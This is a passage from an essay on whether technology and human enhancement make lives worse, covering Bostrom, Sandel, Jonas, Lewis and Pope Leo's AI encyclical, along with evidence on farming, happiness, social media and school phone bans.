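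The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made his name by warning that superintelligent AI might kill everyone, supposes in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that it goes well, and accepts an extreme version of this problem. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which people, like Kaczynski's man with the wishes, have no practical reason to do anything at all. Tiny robots could keep their bodies fit while they slept, and a machine could edit new knowledge into their brains, so they wouldn't even need to exercise to get fit or study to learn.

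To address shallow redundancy, Bostrom recommends a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through things like art, nature, games and conversation. He doesn't insist that everyone develop refined tastes. In a passage that Daniel Smith quotes on a Times of Israel blog, Bostrom allows that a life of brawling, drinking and sleeping late might still be better than "one of deprivation or incessant grind".

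Deep redundancy is harder to answer. Reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander orders Bostrom's suggestions by how much a person demands for life not to feel like cheating.

| What the person demands | What Bostrom offers |
|---|---|
| To feel happy and fulfilled | Safe and varied bliss, produced directly in the brain |
| To enjoy something real | Great art, scientific truths, or another cup of tea |
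| To face a challenge and perhaps fail | Sports and games, such as climbing Everest on foot |
| To make a difference to somebody | A purpose that another person provides |
| To make a difference that nobody has arranged | Religious ritual, or honouring the wishes of dead ancestors |

Borgmann would have rejected bliss on demand. In 1992 he imagined a jogger whose employer offers her a perfect simulation of her favourite mountain run, including the smell of the pines. He thought she would still lose something, because she could start and stop the simulation whenever she liked, while running on a real mountain would commit her to the drive, the weather and the way back.

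Kaczynski would have called Bostrom's games surrogate activities, but the evidence from chess favours Bostrom. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet millions of people still play and don't seem to mind that a machine could find better moves. Alexander raises a different difficulty. If scientists understood genes and training completely, a computer could tell each weightlifter exactly how much she could lift in two years, and there would be little point in holding the contest.

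Bostrom suggests that people could matter to one another by giving each other reasons to act. One person might pledge to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend a reason to climb. Alexander calls this kind of solution a little gimmicky, but ordinary life has better examples. As long as people want particular people in their lives, machines can't make humans entirely redundant. A girl in a school play wants her father in the audience, and a machine that appreciated her acting more couldn't take his place.

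Hammerton finds the weakest point in Bostrom's optimism, which is that nobody in deep utopia could produce anything of value, as a meaningful life must on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that pleasure and beauty might make up for any missing meaning. He doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals, or work out how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* notes that Bostrom's book, written as a lecture course, ends with a dean stopping the final lecture before the lecturer can reveal the meaning of life.

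Alexander's favorite suggestion, which Bostrom makes only in passing, is that people who want real danger could go to places where the machines don't help. A climber who fell there would die. Someone would have to decide in advance whether the machines should rescue a climber who lies in a crevasse shouting that he has changed his mind. A policy of rescuing him would remove most of the danger, but under a policy of refusing, the society that built the machines would let a man die so that climbing could mean something.

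## Why would overcoming human limits be a loss?

The climber in Scott Alexander's example has to go somewhere special to find danger, because machines have removed it everywhere else. Several philosophers and religious thinkers want to keep some limits in ordinary life, including ageing, death and the randomness of each child's genes. Transhumanists hope to overcome these limits with technology, but these critics think that would be a loss even if the treatments were safe, cheap and popular.

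### Goods that seem to need limits

Bill McKibben, an American environmental writer, opens *Enough* (2003) by describing a marathon he ran. He had no hope of winning and ran it to find out what he could do. He argues that he couldn't have found out if his parents had bought him genes for endurance before he was born, because at mile 23 he wouldn't have known whether his own effort or the genes were keeping him going.

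Athletes already start with unequal genes, though. Eero Mäntyranta, a Finnish skier who won seven Olympic medals in the 1960s, had a rare inherited mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than his rivals. He still had to train, and few people would credit the mutation for his medals. McKibben can answer that nobody planned Mäntyranta's mutation, whereas an engineered runner would be carrying out her parents' plan. But a girl whose parents hired a coach when she was four could also say that she was carrying out their plan.

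McKibben's other main argument is better. Genetic upgrades would keep improving, as software does, so a child with the best genes on sale would be out of date by the time her younger brother was born. Parents who disliked the upgrades would still feel they had to buy them. That would be a collective trap, and a worse one than TikTok, because nobody could remove their upgrades the way they can delete an account.

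Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, argued in a 2001 essay on immortality that people take their lives seriously because their time is limited. He finds Homer's gods frivolous, and thinks they can't be brave because they can't risk their lives. He also doubts that extra years would add much, and asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing a quarter more matches.

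A retired player with bad knees might well enjoy more years of play. A person who never aged could still die in an accident, so she would have chances to be brave. And Kass's argument shows at most that life needs some limit, not that the present limit is about right. American life expectancy rose by about thirty years in the twentieth century. Much of the gain came from fewer children dying, but older people also lived longer, and there is little sign that they love one another less or put off everything that matters.

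### Children as gifts

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Sandel (2004) argued that parents who design their children have the wrong attitude to them, whatever happens to the children afterwards. He was worried by "the drive to mastery", a phrase that Books & Culture's *Content & Context* (2004) highlighted. He rejected the usual complaint that a designed child isn't free, pointing out that no child chooses its own genes.

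Sandel thinks parents should appreciate children as gifts, which means accepting them as they come. People choose friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but they don't choose their children that way, so parenthood teaches what the theologian William F. May called "an openness to the unbidden". Christianity Today's *A short reflection the day after Mother's Day* reproduces the passage. Sandel expects that three things would suffer if parents could choose their children's traits.

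- **Humility.** Parents would get less practice in living with what they can't control.
- **Responsibility.** People would blame one another for things that are now luck. A coach who today blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might tomorrow blame him for being too short.
- **Solidarity.** People share risks through insurance partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. Those who were sure of their good genes would want to leave the pool, and the successful would find it easier to think they owed nothing to anyone.

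The argument about responsibility is the most convincing, because what it predicts has already begun to happen. Some parents of children with Down's syndrome report that strangers ask why they didn't have the prenatal test. The argument about solidarity is weaker. Genetic tests can break up an insurance pool even if nobody is enhanced, and a country can keep the pool together by making health insurance compulsory, however much people know about their genetic risks.

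Sandel says his argument doesn't need religion, and many readers have asked how talent can be a gift without a giver. He probably needs only the premise that nobody earns their talents, which an atheist can accept. But a violinist genetically engineered for talent wouldn't have earned hers either. It would be closer to a gift in the usual sense, because her parents gave it to her. She could be as humble about it as anyone else, so the humility at risk is mostly her parents'.

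He also has to say which interventions count as mastery. He allows medicine, because doctors who treat a sick child restore her health rather than try to improve it without limit. Vaccines don't fit this distinction easily, since they give a healthy child resistance to measles she wouldn't naturally have. He can reply that a vaccine still serves health, but then so would a gene that prevented heart disease, and he would have to allow a good deal of genetic engineering.

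### Would less be better?

The Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord took up these arguments in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for a state of affairs because it is the present one. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Among those with the reliable supply, 60 per cent wanted to keep it and fewer than 6 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with the unreliable supply, 58 per cent wanted to keep theirs and fewer than 6 per cent wanted to switch to the more reliable one.

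Their test for this bias works as follows:

1. Take something that comes in degrees, such as average intelligence, and a critic who thinks that raising it would do more harm than good.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would be good.
3. If she says no, she believes that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it.
4. She then owes an explanation, because that would be quite a coincidence. A walker dropped at random in hilly country is unlikely to land on a summit.

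Bostrom and Ord consider several explanations she might give. One is that evolution may have already found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart. But evolution selected for having descendants, which isn't the same as living well, and did so in a world without reading or arithmetic. Another is that change can be expensive. If everyone grew four inches taller, people would need new doors, cars and clothes and would gain little, so Bostrom and Ord accept that average height might as well stay where it is.

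A second version of the test deals with the drawbacks of change. Their own example is a poison in the water supply that dulls everyone's mind, but they suggest that the test would work for life span too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people live to 80 on average and that a new pollutant will cut this to 70. Doctors have a treatment that permanently slows ageing and would bring the average back to 80. Nearly everyone would want it. Many years later the pollutant disappears, and people can now expect to live to 90. If 80 was the right length for a life, people should now shorten their lives to 80 again, perhaps by smoking heavily. That would be absurd, so it seems that living to 90 is better and that people should want the treatment even without the pollutant.

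In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), Kass's council asked whether people had already lengthened life too much and, if so, whether they should undo some of the increase. The members said they wouldn't favour shorter lives and didn't regard the present average as ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council then dropped the subject. Their complaint is justified, and it raises a serious problem for Kass, because anyone who opposes both longer and shorter lives needs to say what is special about the current length.

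Kass could reply that he objects to the ambition to conquer death, not to any particular lifespan. The people in the pollution story don't have that ambition, since they only want to keep what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that it is sometimes hard to tell whether Kass objects to the effects of an intervention or to the mere fact of control. But if he objects to control, he has given up his more interesting claim, that longer lives would be shallower.

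Sandel thinks that ambitious parents already control their children too much, with private coaches and relentless preparation for university, so he can say that less control would be an improvement. Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass their test. David Skrbina's view would pass too, since he wants to go back to the technology of 1200. The test is hardest to pass for people who approve of all the technology they grew up with and want to stop there.

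Critics can also defend an attachment to existing things. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly better, much as people don't replace a friend with a slightly kinder one. That is a good reason not to replace humanity with another species, but a poor reason to refuse ten more years of life to people who are already here, because nobody would be replacing them. Steve Clarke (2016) argues that critics can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that their reversal test suits fewer cases than they thought. Bostrom and Ord themselves concede that the test gives a less definite answer about very large changes, which are the ones transhumanists find most exciting.

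### Giving the bad forecast more weight

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger, was concerned with large changes in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought older moral philosophy dealt mostly with how people treat those around them, because until recently nobody could do much to people living centuries later. Nuclear weapons, pollution and genetic engineering had changed that, so he proposed a new basic duty to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

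The word "genuine" means that survival isn't enough. Jonas thought the most important thing about human beings is that they can take responsibility, for a baby or for the planet. If a government used drugs to make everyone docile and content, humanity would survive but lose this capacity. Jonas defended the duty with a theory about the nature of being, without appealing to God. His best-known example is a newborn baby. He thought its helplessness was enough to show anyone nearby that they ought to look after it.

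Jonas also argued that when nobody knows what will happen, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He gave three reasons. Evolution proceeds in small steps and can tolerate mistakes, while technology advances in huge, fast steps that may leave no time to correct them. People also recognise evils more easily than goods, and often learn what they value by imagining and fearing its loss. Finally, a person may gamble with his own property but not with the existence of humanity, which doesn't belong to him.

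This rule can require refusing a change that would raise the expected value of the future. Suppose a change to human genes has a 99 per cent chance of making everyone's life permanently 5 per cent better and a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. If the future without the change is worth 100, the future with it has an expected value of 0.99 × 105 + 0.01 × 0, or about 104, so someone who goes by expected value should accept. Jonas would refuse, even if the risk were much smaller, because he thought that improvement never justifies staking everything. Most people would probably side with him when the risk is 1 per cent.

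The rule works less well when there are bad forecasts on both sides. Bostrom and Ord point out that cleverer people might be better at stopping a pandemic, so refusing to enhance anyone could be dangerous too. Jonas allowed people to gamble to avert the worst evil, but never merely to make life better. If humanity had a 2 per cent chance of dying out without the genetic change and a 1 per cent chance with it, he could accept the change. But people would then have to compare the probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

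It is also hard to learn from experience whether the rule is any good. The Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes Jonas as insisting that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had turned out fairly well. He is right about some warnings, such as those about the ozone layer. But things also turn out fairly well after a false alarm, so a prophet needs to explain in advance how the disaster would happen.

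Jonas's principle gives only limited support to a general suspicion of enhancement. If genuine human life is life with the capacity for responsibility, a safe drug that made people more patient and far-sighted would make their lives more genuine. Jonas has a much stronger case against anything that would make people easier to manage.

### What Pope Leo accepts and rejects

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), is about protecting the human person in the age of artificial intelligence. The Vatican's official notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), notes that he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which an earlier Pope Leo wrote about industrial workers.

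Leo took his main diagnosis from Pope Francis. In his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*, Francis criticised what he called the "technocratic paradigm", a habit of treating everything as raw material to be controlled, which he thought had spread from engineering into economics and politics. He doubted that people could use technology as a mere instrument, because it also shapes how they live and what choices they have. Ellul and Heidegger had made similar complaints. But Francis also praised medicine and engineering, and said that people still had enough freedom to limit technology and direct it better. In 2023 he added that recent enthusiasm for AI rested on the idea of a human being without limits.

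In paragraph 4 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo denies that technology is "in itself" hostile to humanity, and in paragraph 9 he says that in practice it is "never neutral". These statements are compatible, because making tools can be good and natural for people even if every actual tool has someone's purposes and money behind it. Leo therefore shares much of the diagnosis of those who see technology itself as the threat, but rejects their conclusion.

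Pope Leo wants people to govern AI. At the launch of his encyclical on 25 May, he called for AI to be "disarmed", according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. He said he had chosen a strong word to get attention and that the Church had no technical answers to offer. Other speakers highlighted his writing on the power of a few companies and on the mines that supply minerals for data centres. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that companies like his need critics who can't be swayed by those companies' incentives. The pope's decision to invite Olah strongly suggests that he does not object to AI existing.

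Leo opposes transhumanism and defends human limits. His letter argues that AI can't reproduce the human capacity to suffer, grow and love, an argument that Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's office for doctrine, described as central. Leo writes that people carry lessons "etched like scars" from their failures and disappointments. Christians have a further reason to accept limits. They believe people are creatures who depend on God, so needing help isn't a defect. A nonbeliever can accept part of this. Much of what parents and children mean to each other comes from one having needed the other, and people who never needed anything might find it harder to become close.

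However, suffering breaks some people even if it teaches others, and a person can suffer less without losing the capacity to suffer. Anaesthetics, for example, have spared surgical patients pain without making them shallow. The defence of limits is strongest as an objection to wanting no needs at all. It offers little help in deciding whether to cure a particular disease or slow ageing.

Religious premises don't settle the matter either. The New Atlantis' *Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?* makes a religious case for mastering nature, and dismisses the retreat from technology that Paul Kingsnorth favours as something most people will never accept. It draws on Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik, who found two Adams in the Book of Genesis. One is contemplative and waits on God, while the other is told to master the earth and gains dignity by doing so. The essay's most extreme example is Nikolai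 Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian who believed that God wanted people to use science to raise all their ancestors from the dead. The essay calls this plan ghoulish, but Fedorov derived it from the traditional duty to honour one's parents.

### Power over later people

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar who later wrote the Narnia stories, gave the lectures that became *The Abolition of Man* in February 1943. He wanted to show what power over nature always is, even when nobody misuses it, and said explicitly that he wasn't talking about abuses that better morals would cure.

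1. Power over nature is a power that some people have and can refuse to others. A passenger on an aeroplane can't fly. He depends on whoever sells the tickets, and someone else can use aeroplanes to bomb him.
2. It is also a power of earlier people over later ones, who have to live with what their ancestors made. Lewis's example was contraception, by which the living decide who will exist.
3. In the end science will give some generation the power to decide what its descendants will want and value. A small group within that generation, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, will do the deciding.
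4. Teachers have always shaped children, but they passed on a morality that they thought binding on themselves too. The Conditioners will regard morality as one more thing to manufacture.
5. They therefore can't use morality to choose which values to produce, since that is the very thing they are choosing. They can only follow whichever impulse happens to be strongest.
6. Impulses come from heredity, digestion and the like, which is to say from nature. So when people have finally conquered nature, nature will rule them through the Conditioners.

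Lewis called the shared morality in the fourth step the *Tao*, a term he borrowed from Chinese philosophy because he thought all the great traditions taught much the same things. He thought the argument would still apply if science were publicly owned, because a government would then hold the power over everybody else.

The fifth step is the weakest. A woman who learns that her love for her children evolved doesn't stop loving them or conclude that she has no reason to feed them. A Conditioner who knew where his kindness came from could likewise go on being kind, and could choose kindness for the next generation because he cared what became of them. Lewis would say that such a man has no grounds for preferring his kindness to his cruelty. But Lewis thought that the basic principles of morality can't be proved from anything else, so it isn't clear that he had any better grounds himself.

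The first three steps don't depend on this dispute, and they are alarming enough without it. Suppose the Conditioners are kind and want people to be happy, so they design children who never resent an order. The children grow up content and believe the design was a good idea, and by their own values they are right. An AI system that gave people exactly what they wanted would likewise not reassure a follower of Lewis, because somebody might have decided beforehand what they would want.

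### When technology changes the values

The contented children are an extreme case of a problem with judging technology by its place in a good life. If technology changes what people value, their values may be a poor way to judge it. Philosophers call this change in values "techno-moral change".

Marin and Steinert, in *Twisted thinking*, think it plausible that the contraceptive pill changed sexual morality. Before American regulators approved the pill in 1960, a woman who had sex before marriage ran a considerable risk of having a child with no father to support it. Rules about chastity gave her some protection, although she was punished harshly if she broke them. The pill reduced the risk, more people broke the rules, and the rules came to seem pointless or cruel. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought sex before marriage was wrong fell from about two-thirds in 1969 to about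 half in 1973. The pill can't have been the only cause, since feminism and the growth of universities were changing young women's lives at the same time.

An American woman in 1955 who foresaw the changes the contraceptive pill would bring might have called it a disaster, while her granddaughter might call it one of the best inventions of the century. Each is judging by the values of her own time, and the pill helped shape the values the granddaughter holds.

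Values can change in several other ways, as van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, explain.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value appears | Sustainability, as environmental problems grew in the twentieth century |
| An old value turns out to matter for a technology | Health, once people living near wind turbines complained of the noise |
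| The order of priority | Car designers first protected drivers and passengers, then gave more thought to pedestrians and cyclists |
| The meaning of a value | Privacy, which once suggested a room of one's own and now suggests control over data |
| What a value requires in practice | Animal welfare, after the European Union outlawed battery cages for hens |

Several of these look like moral progress, so the fact that a technology helped to change a value doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Values also don't always give way to new technology. When some people began wearing Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, others felt uneasy near them even when it wasn't recording, which showed that they still held the older idea of privacy as a space where nobody is watching. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy partly because new cameras could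 photograph people without their consent. Both episodes fit Jonas's suggestion that people find out what they value when something threatens it.

Critics of technology can't claim to start from values that technology hasn't shaped. Borgmann admired the family gathered round the hearth, but they gathered there because the fireplace heated only one room. Optimists have the same problem. They often argue that people feared the railway or the telephone and then came to like it, but that proves little if the technology changed what people like.

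Marin and Steinert point out that ordinary critical thinking doesn't help much here, because it takes values as given. A campaigner for sustainability can use it to see that she wastes water at home, but not to decide whether to change her habits or give up the value. They want people to examine the values themselves.

Lewis distinguished between reforming a morality from within and throwing it out to start again. Reforming it from within means showing that one of its rules conflicts with something its own defenders think more important. The change in sexual morality that followed the pill was partly this kind of reform. Someone in 1955 who defended chastity because it protected women and children could have understood the argument that contraception now protected them better. Someone who thought chastity holy would not have accepted that argument, and Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Catholic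 ban on artificial contraception in 1968.

A change of values therefore deserves more trust if its supporters can give reasons that people with the old values would recognise, and if people can still change their minds afterwards. The pill does fairly well by this standard, since a woman can stop taking it and can still argue for chastity, as many people do. Surveillance does worse, because people who are used to it may no longer notice what they gave up, and the cameras are expensive to remove. Designing children never to resent an order fails completely, because nobody gives the children reasons, and once they have grown up, no one will be left who wants to object. Anyone who objects has to do so before the children are born.

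## Is there evidence that technology makes lives worse?

People have lived with farms, factories and phones long enough for researchers to measure some of the effects on health, happiness and skill. Nobody has yet designed a child never to resent an order, so people who argue about such children can only imagine the effects.

### The long record

In 1800, roughly four in ten of the world's children died before age five, compared with fewer than four in a hundred now. Average life expectancy rose over the same period from about 30 years to about 73. The economic historian Michail Moatsos estimates that the share of people who couldn't afford basic food, housing and heating fell from about three-quarters in 1820 to about a tenth in 2018.

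The poverty figures are the least certain, partly because estimates of income in 1820 rest on sparse records. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel used records of wages and heights to argue in 2023 that extreme poverty was unusual in normal times before colonial conquest and the spread of capitalism, and that these upheavals caused much of the misery that later growth relieved. The evidence on child deaths is harder to dispute. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson gathered data in 2013 on hunter-gatherers and historical populations, and in both groups a little under half of children died before adulthood.

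A Manchester weaver who called the factories a disaster in 1840 had good evidence for it. A baby born in the city around that time could expect to live about 25 years, compared with about 40 in England as a whole. Cities became much healthier later, after they built sewers and cleaned their water.

It is also unclear how much of modern technology people need for a long life. The demographer Samuel Preston compared countries in the 1930s and the 1960s, and concluded in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the gain in life expectancy. He found that vaccines, insecticides, knowledge of germs and other factors that let people live longer on the same income explained most of it. This supports a critic like Illich, who could accept vaccines while limiting cars, but not anyone who wants to return to the way people lived in 1200.

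### The bones of early farmers

Skeletons give some support to Dafoe's view that farming left the typical person less healthy. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, archaeologists compared skeletons from before and after the people there came to depend on maize. The later skeletons had about 50 per cent more of the tooth defects that form when a child is starved or ill, and about three times as many bone lesions from infection.

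Shorter skeletons are harder to interpret, because farmers often moved into a region and brought different genes. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues accounted for this by predicting the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their DNA and comparing the predictions with their bones. Relative to the people who came before them, early farmers were almost 4 centimetres shorter than expected from their DNA, and heights recovered gradually over the following millennia.

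Skeletal lesions can be a misleading measure of health, though. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a disease takes time to mark bone, so a skeleton with lesions may belong to someone strong enough to survive an illness that killed others too quickly to leave a trace. A cemetery full of damaged bones could therefore come from the healthier village. The DNA study is less open to this objection than the lesion counts, and their results agree, so the usual view that farming harmed health is probably right, although this evidence doesn't show whether farmers were less happy.

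### Does a richer country become a happier one?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that rich people in the United States were happier than poor people, but that Americans as a whole had become no happier since the 1940s, although their incomes had grown a great deal. He suggested that people judge their income by comparing it with what others have, so they feel no better off when everyone's income rises by the same proportion.

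His critics say that the effect of income is real but easy to miss, because what counts is the percentage by which income rises. Angus Deaton tested this in 2008 with Gallup's surveys of more than 100 countries, in which people place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. The averages fit a simple formula:

ladder score = *a* + 0.84 × ln(income per head)

Doubling a country's income adds about 0.6 of a point to life satisfaction (0.84 × ln 2), whether income rises from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. In 2008, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued that countries also tend to become happier as their economies grow. They thought happiness in Japan, one of Easterlin's best examples, looked flat only because the surveyors had changed their question.

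The United States is still a difficult case for Easterlin's critics, who argue that economic growth makes people happier. American income per head roughly doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-2000s, but reported happiness, which the main survey measured on a different scale, did not rise. Stevenson and Wolfers replied that much of the growth had gone to the rich. Easterlin answered that his critics were confusing the effects of booms and recessions with those of long-term growth. In 2012 he and his colleagues showed that Chinese life satisfaction was no higher in 2010 than in 1990, though income per head had at least quadrupled. Many Chinese workers had lost secure jobs and the welfare that came with them.

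Newer figures partly support both sides. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2006–2010 with 2023–2025 and finds that life evaluations rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell significantly in 41. Among Western industrial countries, however, 15 had significant falls and only four had significant rises. So growth may well raise happiness more in Poland than in Canada. Even if Easterlin is entirely right that growth failed to make people happier, that doesn't show that technology made them miserable.

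### Meaning in richer and poorer countries

A ladder of life satisfaction measures only part of flourishing. For *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked 202,898 people in 22 countries two questions on each of six topics: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Income per head in these countries ranged from about $1,300 in Tanzania to about $80,000 in the United States, according to *The psychometric network of individual flourishing*.

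| Country | Average score (0–10) without the money questions | With the money questions |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 | 8.10 |
| Mexico | 8.19 | 7.64 |
| Nigeria | 7.82 | 7.37 |
| Tanzania | 7.48 | 7.19 |
| United States | 7.18 | 7.11 |
| Sweden | 7.04 | 7.10 |
| United Kingdom | 6.88 | 6.79 |
| Japan | 5.93 | 5.89 |

Many rich countries did comparatively well on financial security and on how people evaluated their lives, but often worse on meaning, relationships and helping others. Borgmann would have expected roughly this. VanderWeele and colleagues call the negative relationship between meaning and income per head "particularly striking", but say they are not claiming that one causes the other.

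Comparisons of average flourishing across the 22 countries call for caution. Israel is rich but came near the top, and Turkey is much poorer than Sweden but came second from the bottom. People in different cultures use a 0-to-10 scale differently, and translators can't always find equivalent words, so the researchers ask readers not to treat the averages as a ranking. The study included none of the poorest countries. Within most of the countries studied, people with more education reported flourishing more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that modern life is bad for people.

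The researchers suspect that religion explains the differences between countries. Across all 22, people who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, while people who never attended averaged 6.86. That gap is wider than the one between Nigeria and the United States. A critic of technology would need other evidence to argue that technology helped reduce attendance.

*Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, a larger study of 1.2 million people in 162 countries between 2009 and 2019, found the highest flourishing scores in New Zealand, Ireland and Australia. In the newer study, Australia came only 19th of 22 when the money questions were left out. The two studies used different questions, and if that can move a country from near the top to near the bottom, its rank is weak evidence of how well its people are doing.

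### Taking people off their phones

Surveys like these can't separate phones from everything else that changed at the same time. Experiments can, at least for short periods.

In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 1,700 American Facebook users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for $102 or less, and paid a randomly chosen group to do so for four weeks. The paid group's well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a person from the exact middle of the range to just above 53 per cent of people. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as a yardstick for other results. In two larger experiments before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 users in total, deactivating Facebook improved mood by 0.06 standard deviations and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04.

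These effects are small, and they come from adults who left while their friends stayed, so they don't include any harm that a person can't escape by quitting on their own. Luca Braghieri and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2022 study of Facebook's initial spread from one American college to the next between 2004 and 2006. After Facebook arrived at a college, students' mental health got worse compared with colleges that didn't have it yet. The effect was again a little under 0.09 standard deviations. But students then used Facebook on computers, and much of what they did was look at one another's profiles, so the result may not apply to TikTok.

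Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked 467 iPhone users to install an app that blocked the phone's internet connection for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online with a computer. A randomly chosen half started at once, and the other half waited two weeks. Daily screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes to 161, then rose to 265 after the block ended. Attention, mental health and well-being all improved. The gain in attention was about as large as the loss that comes with ten years of ageing, and the improvement in depression was larger than the average effect of antidepressants.

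The comparison with antidepressants makes the phone block look more effective than it is. Researchers test a drug against a placebo, so they subtract any improvement that comes from expecting to feel better. Nobody can give a placebo for losing the internet, and these participants knew what the study was about. They had also volunteered, yet only 57 per cent installed the app and a quarter kept the block on for the full two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Those who kept it on for at least ten days already had better mental health and attention than the others before the study began.

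People may benefit from using a technology less without giving it up entirely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups felt better than a control group, and four months later the people who had only cut down were doing better than those who had abstained. This result supports Illich's idea of limits over total refusal.

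### Haidt and his critics

The fiercest argument is about teenagers. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt claimed in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media had caused an epidemic of mental illness among the young. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) now separate the question of whether social media is reasonably safe for children from the question of whether its spread in the early 2010s did much to cause the rise in mental illness in many Western countries a few years later.

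Critics of technology have a strong case on safety. They point to cyberbullying and to sextortion, in which criminals blackmail children over sexual images. A product that exposes millions of children to blackmail is unsafe even if it doesn't lower average happiness. But these harms come from misuse, so someone who believes that technology is only as good as its users can acknowledge all of them and still hold that view.

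The evidence for the historical claim is much weaker. According to Helliwell and colleagues, teenagers use social media about as much in most of the world as they do in the West, yet young people's well-being has fallen, both absolutely and relative to adults, only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In Latin America, young people use social media heavily and are happy. Social media use alone therefore can't explain why well-being fell only in some places.

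Haidt could answer that social media does more damage where families and communities are already weak, and some evidence supports this. In a survey of more than 270,000 pupils in 47 countries, Western European girls who spent over seven hours a day on social media rated their lives almost a full point lower, out of ten, than girls who spent less than an hour. The gap was about half as large for girls elsewhere and roughly zero for boys outside the West. But unhappiness may also lead girls to spend more time online. Across the countries surveyed, pupils with a strong sense of belonging at school rated their lives higher than those with a weak one, and this gap was six times as large as the gap between light and heavy users of social media.

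The *World Happiness Report* concludes that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries, though one of its chapters finds that differences in social media use and its effects don't account for the large falls. Karen Lloyd-Hurwitz and Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist long sceptical of Haidt's claims, examined three official reviews of the evidence in the same volume. The reviews reached different conclusions, and fewer than 1 per cent of their sources overlapped.

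Schools and governments have begun running their own experiments. Allcott and colleagues compared American schools where pupils lock their phones in magnetic pouches all day with similar schools without pouches. The data cover more than 43,000 schools, according to *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate* (Zaske, 2026). Teachers at schools that adopted the pouches said the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons had dropped from 61 to 13 per cent. In the first year, suspensions rose by about 16 per cent and pupils' well-being fell by 0.2 standard deviations. By the third year, well-being was 0.16 standard deviations higher than before, a bigger gain than adults got from leaving Facebook.

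Test scores barely changed. High-school pupils improved very slightly in maths, middle-school pupils got very slightly worse, and the researchers can rule out an average gain of more than 0.008 standard deviations. They also found no clear change in attendance, attention or online bullying. Bans in other countries have had mixed results. Test scores rose in England and Rio de Janeiro but not in Sweden. In Norway, girls' grades improved and pupils had fewer mental health appointments.

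The later gain in well-being is encouraging, but it can only be seen at schools that adopted pouches early, and those schools may differ from the rest. Pupils also get their phones back in the afternoon, so if most of the harm comes from using phones late at night, pouches at school would do little to prevent it.

Australia's age limit should have been a better test, because it covers the whole day and every child under 16, but so far it has mainly tested whether companies will enforce it. The national regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the limit began in December 2025 and again about three months later. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account fell from about 52 to 42 per cent, while the share using at least one restricted platform fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. More than half said the platforms had never asked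 them to confirm their age. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a separate study of 408 adolescents, which also found that more than 85 per cent of under-16s were still on the restricted platforms. Because the children had hardly stopped using the apps, finding no change in their mental health would not have been evidence against Haidt's argument.

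### What happens when the AI is switched off

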